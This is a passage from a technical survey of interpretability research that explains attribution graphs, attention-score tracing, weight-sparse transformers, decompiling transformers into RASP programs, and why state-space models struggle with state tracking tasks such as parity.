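where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming links. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the method removes the nodes and links with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

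*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

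The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

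Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break before it. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word only if the edit was made at the line break, not at the positions between it and the final word. The plan therefore behaves like information stored at one position for later use, rather than a state that the model copies forward and updates with each word. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

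### Errors and fixed attention

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

One reason is that the replacement is inaccurate without its error nodes. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement with the most features gave the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately hard test prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Error nodes correct the output but don't explain it, because nothing in the graph leads into them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph did not show how the model had recognised the request.

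A graph can also match the model's output on one prompt without matching its mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's links are therefore more reliable when they span fewer layers.

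Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed describe the output-value side of attention, which determines what information a head moves, but omit the query-key side, which determines where the head reads from. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph contains a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to this answer. It doesn't show why any head read that position, although finding that position is the main function of an induction head. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the option containing 1945, but not how it chose that option.

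### Tracing attention scores

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the missing half. They describe each residual-stream vector as a sum of features plus an error. Since an attention score is a product of two such vectors, it expands into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{f} \sum_{g} \alpha_f(i)\, \alpha_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

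Here $\alpha_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at position $i$, and $v_f$ is the feature's direction in the residual stream. A large term means that $f$ at the current position and $g$ at the earlier one together made the head attend to the earlier position. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

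In the Aunt Sally text, the relevant heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because a feature there marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the important heads, about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common aunts' names instead. They probably needed to edit so many heads because others compensate. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many edits had the same effect.

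The circuit roughly resembles the textbook induction head. An earlier group of heads copies information from "Aunt" to "Sally", but it finds "Aunt" by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", as well as by position. The copied information is mostly "the last token was Aunt", as in the two-layer account. But the later heads that attend to "Sally" match names in general and names of aunts and uncles, which is broader than matching one exact token. The two-layer account therefore explains the main idea but misses part of what determines where these heads attend.

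The method also found mechanisms the researchers had not expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and another set attends to it if the colour doesn't fit. The model doesn't seem to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

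The feature pairs explain the attention scores but don't fully explain the attention weights, because softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at every other position. A head may read one position mainly because the scores elsewhere are low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Error terms also remain a problem. On the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found features that mark the correct answer and showed that moving them changes the model's choice, but they could not trace how the model computes those features from the question because of error nodes.

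*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the few directions in the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) rewrites a head's computation as symbolic rules, each of which raises or lowers an output feature when particular features appear at two positions.

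### Networks trained to have small circuits

The methods above try to explain a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

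They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task well with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

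One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This is almost the simplest form of the split between query-key and output-value circuits.

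Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head attends equally to all positions, so it averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head applies a threshold to the average. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

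Gao and colleagues used this to predict that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, even with none of its components removed. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness. The cause is the same $1/n$ dilution that made Adriaensen and Maene's transformer ignore an early zero. No one could have predicted this error from a state machine either.

These sparse models take a lot of compute to train for what they can do, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. They found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and fully explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day. They also describe early attempts to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that the sparse model's circuits might explain the ordinary model.

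### From single prompts to all text

Two publications from 2026 try to describe components across the full range of a model's inputs, rather than on one prompt or task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for examining attention heads this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights.

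One method sets a single feed-forward weight to zero and records the positions where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short Python function meant to pick out those positions. The function is tested by restoring the weight only where it applies, which must undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else may undo at most 25%. A function that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count.

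On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed the test, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training makes a clear difference, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, and it excludes attention weights.

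### Coverage, prediction and checking

A state machine gives an answer for every possible string, while most circuits explain a model's behavior on a much narrower range of inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that circuits usually apply only to particular input lengths and templates, which is one reason they try to recover whole programs instead. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. The quotation-mark circuit covers more inputs, but the model only has to choose between a single and a double mark, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model decides that a string should end.

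Circuits are better for predicting the effects of changes inside the network, though the predictions are often rough. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to.

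State machines are much easier to check than circuits, because a single new string can show that the machine is wrong. Checking a circuit usually requires interventions, whose results depend on how researchers carry them out. In their main tests, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of features instead of setting them to zero, chose the range of layers that had the greatest effect, and kept attention fixed. These choices make it easier to confirm a graph than to refute it. Gao and colleagues' bracket test is more convincing because it needed no intervention. Their circuit predicted an error on ordinary inputs, which anyone with access to the model can check.

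## Explaining transformers as programs over whole sequences

A program over whole sequences could cover every input, as a state machine does, without describing steps that a transformer may not take. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a language for such programs, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Recurrent networks already had the finite-state machine as a computational model, and they wanted a counterpart for transformers.

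### Select, aggregate, apply

RASP has two kinds of variable: sequences, which have one value for each position of the input, and selectors, which are tables with an entry for every pair of positions. A program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input symbols) and `indices` (their positions, counted from 0), and makes new variables with three operations:

- Select compares every position with every other and makes a selector that marks the pairs that meet a condition.
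- Aggregate gives each position the average of some sequence over the positions selected for it.
- An element-wise operation applies the same function separately at each position.

Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and element-wise operations correspond to the feed-forward network. A parity program takes four lines:

```
up_to_here = select(indices, indices, <=)
share      = aggregate(up_to_here, 1 if tokens == "1" else 0)
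count      = share * (indices + 1)
answer     = "odd" if count % 2 == 1 else "even"
```

On the input 1 0 1 1, the sequences take these values:

| Variable | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `share` | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| `count` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `answer` | odd | odd | even | odd |

An automaton takes one step per symbol, while a RASP program takes one step per line, and each line computes a whole sequence or selector from earlier variables. Sequences such as `count` replace the automaton's states, and operations replace its transition function. No answer in the table depends on the answer before it. A longer input makes the sequences longer but adds no lines to the program, just as it adds no layers to a transformer. Because a transformer's number of layers is fixed, RASP has no loops whose number of iterations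 depends on the input.

RASP allows any element-wise function, which makes parity look easier than it is. The remainder `% 2` is a single operation in RASP but the hard part for a feed-forward network. A short RASP program therefore shows that a transformer could do a task, but doesn't show that training will find the solution. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to follow one of their programs with 99.9% accuracy, but they also trained its attention weights to match the program's selections.

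Narrower dialects are meant to include only what transformers learn easily. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces RASP-L, in which selection is causal by default and the core functions work on integers. It proposes that if a task has a short program in this dialect, a transformer trained on short inputs will generalise to longer ones. C-RASP, which can't express parity, supports similar predictions.

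### Compiled and readable transformers

*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know exactly which program such a network runs, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Several groups have tried to recover these programs. Success would be only weak evidence that a method works on ordinary networks, though, because a compiler may arrange the weights much more neatly than training does.

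In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained Transformer Programs, modified transformers that people can read as programs because their variables and attention are discrete. These transformers also store the outputs of their attention heads side by side instead of adding them together in one residual stream, so it is clear where each piece of information came from. As with recurrent networks designed to have discrete states, success with these transformers is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

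### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues start with a transformer trained in the usual way and translate it into a program, which they call decompilation. Their dialect, D-RASP, uses softmax attention, so a position can give different weights to the positions it attends to. The two initial variables are still readable. One has an entry for each possible token, and the other has an entry for each possible position.

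The main obstacle to an exact translation is layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues replace this with multiplication by fixed numbers:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma^2(x)$ is their variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The new factor $\gamma'$ is the same for every input. The whole step is now linear, so token and position information can pass through it separately.

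The translation gives each route through the network its own variable. In the first layer, an attention score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A model with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Huang and colleagues prove that the program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer if the change to layer normalisation makes no difference.

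When the network has several layers, the translation is too long to be useful to a reader. A model with four layers and four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The last layer accounts for 16 million of them, because each of its four heads needs a line for every pair of the 2,000 variables that come before that layer.

In the next step, causal pruning, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the originals. A learned constant usually replaces whatever a closed connection carried. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then individual routes, and finally the parts of the attention scores.

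They then try to replace each remaining operation with a simple one from a library. For example, a matrix with large values just off the diagonal becomes "attend to the previous position", and a feed-forward network might become "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits, a person has to interpret the matrix or examples of the operation's inputs and outputs.

Decompilation counts as successful if the program and the model make the same predictions on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a mismatch if they disagree at any scored position, so this standard is much stricter than 90% agreement on individual symbols.

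For a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the 16,201,616 lines shrank to three:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line gives equal weight to every position, so it computes the share of each letter. The second uses each letter's share as its score, with an exception for special tokens, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, the program started with 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one, so the larger model's extra layers were evidently unnecessary. MIPS, the method for recurrent networks, also produces a short program, but one that updates a stored state one symbol at a time.

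### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers on strings of up to 50 symbols, tested them on strings of up to 150, and kept the model that generalised best for each task.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Finite-state languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

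Parity was one of the failures. The best parity model was right on 94% of strings of the training length but only 63% of the longest strings, and decompilation did not recover the four-line program above or any other program.

Sorting shows why a program can be a better explanation than a state machine. Given the numbers 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model must output 4, 9, 10 and 15. At each step, the extracted program gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the last one written, so after 4 it picks 9. It stops when no larger number is left. A state machine would need a different state for every set of numbers it might have read, and the 150 possible numbers in this task form $2^{150}$ sets. The program doesn't need to store the set because it searches the input again at each step.

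Even when a small state machine exists, the program can work differently. To recognize strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols, a two-state machine switches state at every symbol. The extracted program finds the position of the start symbol and checks whether the current position is an even distance from it. This works only at positions whose vectors the network has learned, so Huang and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training to make sure the network learned them. The two-state machine gives the same answers but does not show that the network depends on position vectors.

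### Nested brackets as a machine and as a program

The clearest comparison uses the language of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, where a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one. A state machine for this language has five states for the depths 0 to 4, plus a reject state for strings that close too many brackets or nest more than four deep. On a a b, it moves from depth 0 to 1, then to 2, then back to 1.

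The program that Huang and colleagues extracted has four lines. It computes the shares of start symbols, opening brackets and closing brackets among the symbols read so far. If we write these shares as $s$, $a$ and $b$, the program decides what may come next by three rules:

- An opening bracket may follow if $a - b < 4s$.
- A closing bracket may follow if $a > b$.
- The string may end if $a = b$.

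The start symbol serves as a unit of measurement. It appears exactly once, so its share shrinks at the same rate as a single bracket's contribution as the string gets longer.

| Prefix | State of the machine | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | $(a-b)/s$ | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | depth 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a or the end |
| a | depth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | a or b |
| a a | depth 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | a or b |
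| a a b | depth 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | a or b |

Both explanations give the same answers here, and the sixth column equals the depth. But the machine gets the last depth by subtracting one from the previous depth, while the program calculates new shares from the whole prefix. If we changed the shares calculated for `a a`, the program's answer after `a a b` would stay the same.

The two explanations give different results for invalid strings. The prefix b a closes a bracket before opening one, so the machine enters the reject state and stays there. The program treats b a and a b the same because both contain one bracket of each kind, so it must allow the string to end after either.

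We don't know what the transformer does after b a, because Huang and colleagues trained and tested it only on valid strings. They pruned information that made no difference on valid strings, but it might matter on invalid ones. Adriaensen and Maene found that reject states were missing in transformers trained only on valid strings, so the program's prediction is plausible. A RASP program by Weiss and colleagues for a related bracket language avoids the problem by checking whether closing brackets ever outnumbered opening ones. That check takes a second layer, and the transformer for depth four has only one.

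The program also suggests that long strings will be harder, because the network has to distinguish smaller differences. After 150 brackets, one more opening bracket changes the difference $a - b$ by less than 0.01. The model's accuracy was 100% on strings of up to 100 symbols and 98.3% on strings of 101 to 150. A state machine gives no reason to expect any drop. The drop is consistent with the program, though one this small could have other causes.

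In principle, changing the 4 to a 12 would let the same program handle a depth limit of 12, whereas the machine would need eight more states. But the trained models use variations on the counting method rather than its simplest version. The program extracted from the depth-12 model has 14 lines and combines two different averages of the brackets. The depth-2 program gives opening and closing brackets different weights, which later steps have to correct.

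### Explaining the failed extractions

Huang and colleagues call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs. The evidence for the successful cases is good because the programs come from models trained in the ordinary way and match them on strings up to three times the training length, including strings where the model could have failed.

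The failed cases are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute failures on models that don't generalise to the models themselves, which probably contain no short program to extract. But they required each program to reproduce the model's errors on long strings. To see how much this mattered, they took six models that were nearly perfect at the training length but poor beyond it, and tried to match only their behaviour on strings of up to 50 symbols. Decompilation then succeeded for three. The other three still failed, which is better evidence that their mechanisms are complicated.

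The five languages for which decompilation failed even though the models generalised are a bigger problem for the claim. In all five cases, fixing the scale in layer normalisation changed the model's behaviour too much. One of the five is the bracket language with a depth limit of three, although the method worked for limits of two, four and twelve. This language is unlikely to need a fundamentally different algorithm. The model may have learned an unusual solution, or a simple program that the method can't express without the original layer normalisation.

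Another of the five requires the network to remember whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. This is a memory cell, which C-RASP can't express, so the theory fits the failed extraction but not the successful generalisation. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy to reveal the model's errors.

The link between generalisation and decompilation is also imperfect across training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. When the task was to find the majority symbol in three interleaved strings, none of the ten models generalised, but two could be decompiled. When it was to copy strings where no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, all ten generalised, but only seven could be decompiled.

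When a method fails to recover a program from a transformer, the cause may be the model or the method, and the method's results don't always show which. Testing the method on networks compiled from known programs could help, because a failure there would have to come from the method.

The extracted programs also leave a lot for people to interpret. The library replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of feed-forward operations. The rest remain as matrices or examples of inputs and outputs. The replacements sometimes made the program less accurate. For one interleaved-majority model, they reduced the program's agreement with the model from 92% to 80%.

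It is unclear how far the results extend to language models. The method requires GPT-2-style position vectors, while newer language models typically encode position in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it. They note that many of the extracted programs don't use position at all. They doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, but think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads, which their method recovered automatically from a copying model, are the best reason to expect this.

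### When two programs are the same explanation

A network can change its program during training, as Huang and colleagues found in a model that copies strings without repeated pairs. At an early checkpoint, the model compared each of the last two symbols separately and added the results in its attention scores. By the end of training, a feed-forward network first combined three neighbouring symbols into one code, and attention then compared the codes. The model's accuracy hardly changed between the early checkpoint and the end of training.

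Models with different wiring can still give the same program. The ten models that found the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs between them, but all ten gave the same program. Each model had one layer with four heads, and the program doesn't record which heads carry out an operation.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first writing it down. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, Sun and Toneva make variants of a model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to the original model's than to a second model's, allowing for any linear transformation. If the two models share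 an interpretation, the variants should be closer to each model about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

One test of the score used six handwritten RASP solutions for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. Each solution had 100 variants, all with at least 96% accuracy. Models with the same solution had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting solutions, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The score therefore detects differences that accuracy misses and reflects how similar two algorithms are.

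Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

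If the test is reliable, researchers could decompile a small model and check whether its program also describes a larger one. They would still need some circuit analysis of both models. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on the circuits from the earlier studies to decide which components they could safely change.

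## Convolutional networks, state-space models and written reasoning steps

How well a state machine explains a network depends largely on what state the network carries from one symbol to the next and how it can update that state. Convolutional networks carry none. State-space models carry a state of fixed size but can update it only in restricted ways. A transformer that writes out its reasoning carries some of its state in the text.

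### Networks with a fixed window

A convolutional network computes the output at each position from a fixed number of neighbouring symbols, using the same weights everywhere. If the output depends only on the last $k$ symbols, a finite-state machine can reproduce the network's behaviour by using those $k$ symbols as its state. For zeros and ones, that takes up to $2^k$ states for full windows and another $2^k - 1$ for prefixes shorter than $k$. The network itself rereads the window at every position instead of storing this state.

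A window is enough to detect three zeros in a row, but not to compute parity. With a window of three, 1 0 1 1 and 0 0 1 1 look identical because both end in 0 1 1. The first has an odd number of ones and the second has an even number, so the network must get one of them wrong. The same argument works for any window length $k$. On random strings longer than the window, the network is right exactly half the time, because the symbols outside the window are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

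Extra layers widen the window. If every layer combines two positions and looks twice as far back as the layer below, ten layers cover 1,024 symbols. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of connections to combine state transitions in their logarithmic-depth construction, so a convolutional network of this kind could in principle run any small state machine on strings of up to 1,024 symbols. On random strings of 1,025 symbols, it would compute parity no better than chance because its window would miss one symbol.

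Many convolutional networks overcome the limit of their window by adding up the outputs of all positions before they answer, which lets them count. A plain feedforward network, which takes a whole string of fixed length as one vector, can count too. In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) examined small networks of both kinds, along with recurrent networks and transformers. Some were trained and others were built by hand, and all solved three tasks perfectly: parity, checking for at least one 1, and checking that there are no zeros. The hidden vectors of the recurrent networks moved between regions that matched the automaton's states. The non-recurrent networks counted the symbols and divided the space of possible counts into one region per answer.

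Llarena argues that automata still explain the counting networks, because the sum can be unrolled into a series of additions. For 1 0 1 1, the running totals are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which correspond to odd, odd, even and odd. However, a network that adds all four symbols in one operation never holds the first three totals, so these steps exist only in the analysis. The tasks also suit counting unusually well, because none depends on the order of the symbols.

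### Attention with a state of fixed size

A transformer has to keep every key because the softmax weights can't be worked out until the query arrives. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses each score directly as a weight. The sum can then be rearranged so that the query comes last:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{output}_t &= \sum_{j \le t} (\text{query}_t \cdot \text{key}_j)\, \text{value}_j \\
&= \Big( \sum_{j \le t} \text{key}_j\, \text{value}_j^\top \Big)^{\!\top} \text{query}_t \\
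&= H_t^\top\, \text{query}_t, \qquad \text{where } H_t = H_{t-1} + \text{key}_t\, \text{value}_t^\top
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrix $H_t$ is a hidden state of fixed size. If each key and each value has 64 numbers, $H_t$ has 4,096 numbers whether the model has read ten symbols or ten thousand.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, credit this result to Katharopoulos and colleagues, who published it in 2020. They place linear attention in a larger family of linear recurrent networks, whose layers all have the form

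$$H_t = A(x_t)\, H_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$. The designs differ mainly in the matrix $A$, which determines what happens to the old state. S4 and Mamba are called state-space models, after the models of continuous dynamical systems that inspired them.

| Design | The matrix $A$ | Effect on the old state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | identity | keeps all of it |
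| S4 | the same matrix for every symbol | changes it in the same way at every step |
| Mamba | diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1 that depend on the input | fades each entry separately |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t\, \text{key}_t\, \text{key}_t^\top$ | partly erases what it stored under the current key |

Together, the states of all the layers have the three properties that automaton extraction relies on. They contain everything about the past that the future depends on, their size is fixed, and the same rule updates them at every step.

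The update is linear so that training can run in parallel. If we write $A_t$ for $A(x_t)$ and $B_t$ for $B(x_t)$ and start from an empty state, unrolling the recurrence gives

$$H_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

A layer can therefore compute its thousandth state without first computing the 999th, much as a transformer can compose moves. This makes these networks fast to train, but it also suggests they may share some of a transformer's limitations.

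### Why having a state is not enough

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, stay within TC0 when their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. So unless TC0 equals NC1, neither S4 nor Mamba can track arbitrary shuffles of five objects at every input length with a fixed number of layers.

The proof depends on the product of matrices in the unrolled formula. In S4, this product is a power of one fixed matrix. In Mamba, all the matrices are diagonal, so each diagonal entry of the product is an ordinary product of numbers. Shallow circuits can compute both. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, but the order of the swaps matters in the three-box example.

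Merrill and colleagues call the state of state-space models an illusion. That is a little strong, because the network stores the state, updates it and relies on it, so it is a mechanistic state. But the update rule is not flexible enough to copy the transitions of the machine the network is supposed to follow.

They also trained models on three tasks with 60 states each: addition modulo 60 and two tasks in which order matters, one solvable and one based on the non-solvable group $A_5$. For each task, they recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer for every task and length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer on the two tasks where order matters.

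The theorem predicts this result for $A_5$ but not for the solvable task, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether these models can't express a solution or whether training fails to find it. The state did provide some benefit, since S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer on these two tasks and often needed fewer.

A modified S4, in which the input determines the whole matrix $A$, learned all three tasks with one layer. This matrix can contain the machine's transition table, with a 1 wherever the current symbol leads from one state to another. It was unclear whether this would be practical for large language models, partly because long products of unrestricted matrices can grow or shrink uncontrollably.

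### Parity and a negative number

Parity needs much less than a full matrix. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and that reading a 1 changes it from $h$ to $ah + 1$. On a string of ones, the state develops like this:

| Ones read | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = -1$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | even |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 1 | odd |
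| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 0 | even |

With $a = 0.5$, the state approaches 2, and successive values soon become too close for the computer to distinguish. With $a = 1$, the state is a count. The network must still compute whether the count is odd, and the count eventually becomes too large to store exactly. Only $a = -1$ gives the two states of the parity machine. If a 0 leaves the state unchanged, the input 1 0 1 1 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

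Mamba's entries lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot use $a = -1$. Grazzi and colleagues generalize this result by proving that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if the matrix $A$ in some layer can have a negative or complex eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. DeltaNet's eigenvalues also lie between 0 and 1, so the result applies to it too.

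To repair this, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each of Mamba's entries $s$ with $2s - 1$, which extends the range to between −1 and 1, and doubled the $\beta$ term in DeltaNet. Neither change requires extra computation. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. In the table, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, and each figure is the best of three runs.

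| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, original | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, extended | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, extended | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba still did poorly on modular arithmetic. Multiplying by a negative number can make a state alternate between two values, but counting modulo 3 needs a cycle of three values. A matrix can produce this cycle by rotating a vector 120 degrees, which no diagonal matrix of real numbers can do.

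DeltaNet is better at these tasks because its extended matrices include reflections. In the three-box example, the state can be written as a vector with a 1 for the box that holds the ball. A reflection can exchange the first two entries, which is the swap a, turning (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0). In the original DeltaNet, $\beta$ can't go above 1, and the strongest update turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the state no longer shows which of the two boxes holds the ball.

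A shuffle that moves $k$ objects takes up to $k - 1$ reflections, so an arbitrary shuffle of five objects can take four. DeltaNet applies one reflection per input symbol in each layer. When Grazzi and colleagues allowed only swaps of two objects, the extended DeltaNet learned to track five objects with a single layer. With arbitrary shuffles, the sequence accuracy of every model they tested fell to zero before length 30. When they spread each shuffle over four input symbols, a five-layer model stayed accurate for about 50 shuffles.

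*DeltaProduct* (2025) builds the extra reflections into the network by updating the state several times per symbol. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can recognise any regular language with enough reflections per symbol, though their construction may need up to $2^{|Q|}$ layers for a machine with $|Q|$ states. In *Yggdrasil* (2026), each layer uses the output of the layer below to select one transition from a stored bank. This design can also represent every finite automaton.

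Grazzi and colleagues also trained extended models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text. Training was stable, and the extended models performed about as well overall as the originals. The extended DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics slightly better than the original, as one would expect if those texts require more state tracking.

### Rounding and missing extractions

The theorem about parity assumes that the multiplications in the update are exact. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network with no negative eigenvalues that can still determine whether a string of a's has an even length, because its arithmetic rounds the results. In the same study, trained recurrent models without negative eigenvalues also learned tasks that involve modular counters. It is unclear whether the trained models use rounding as the constructed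 network does.

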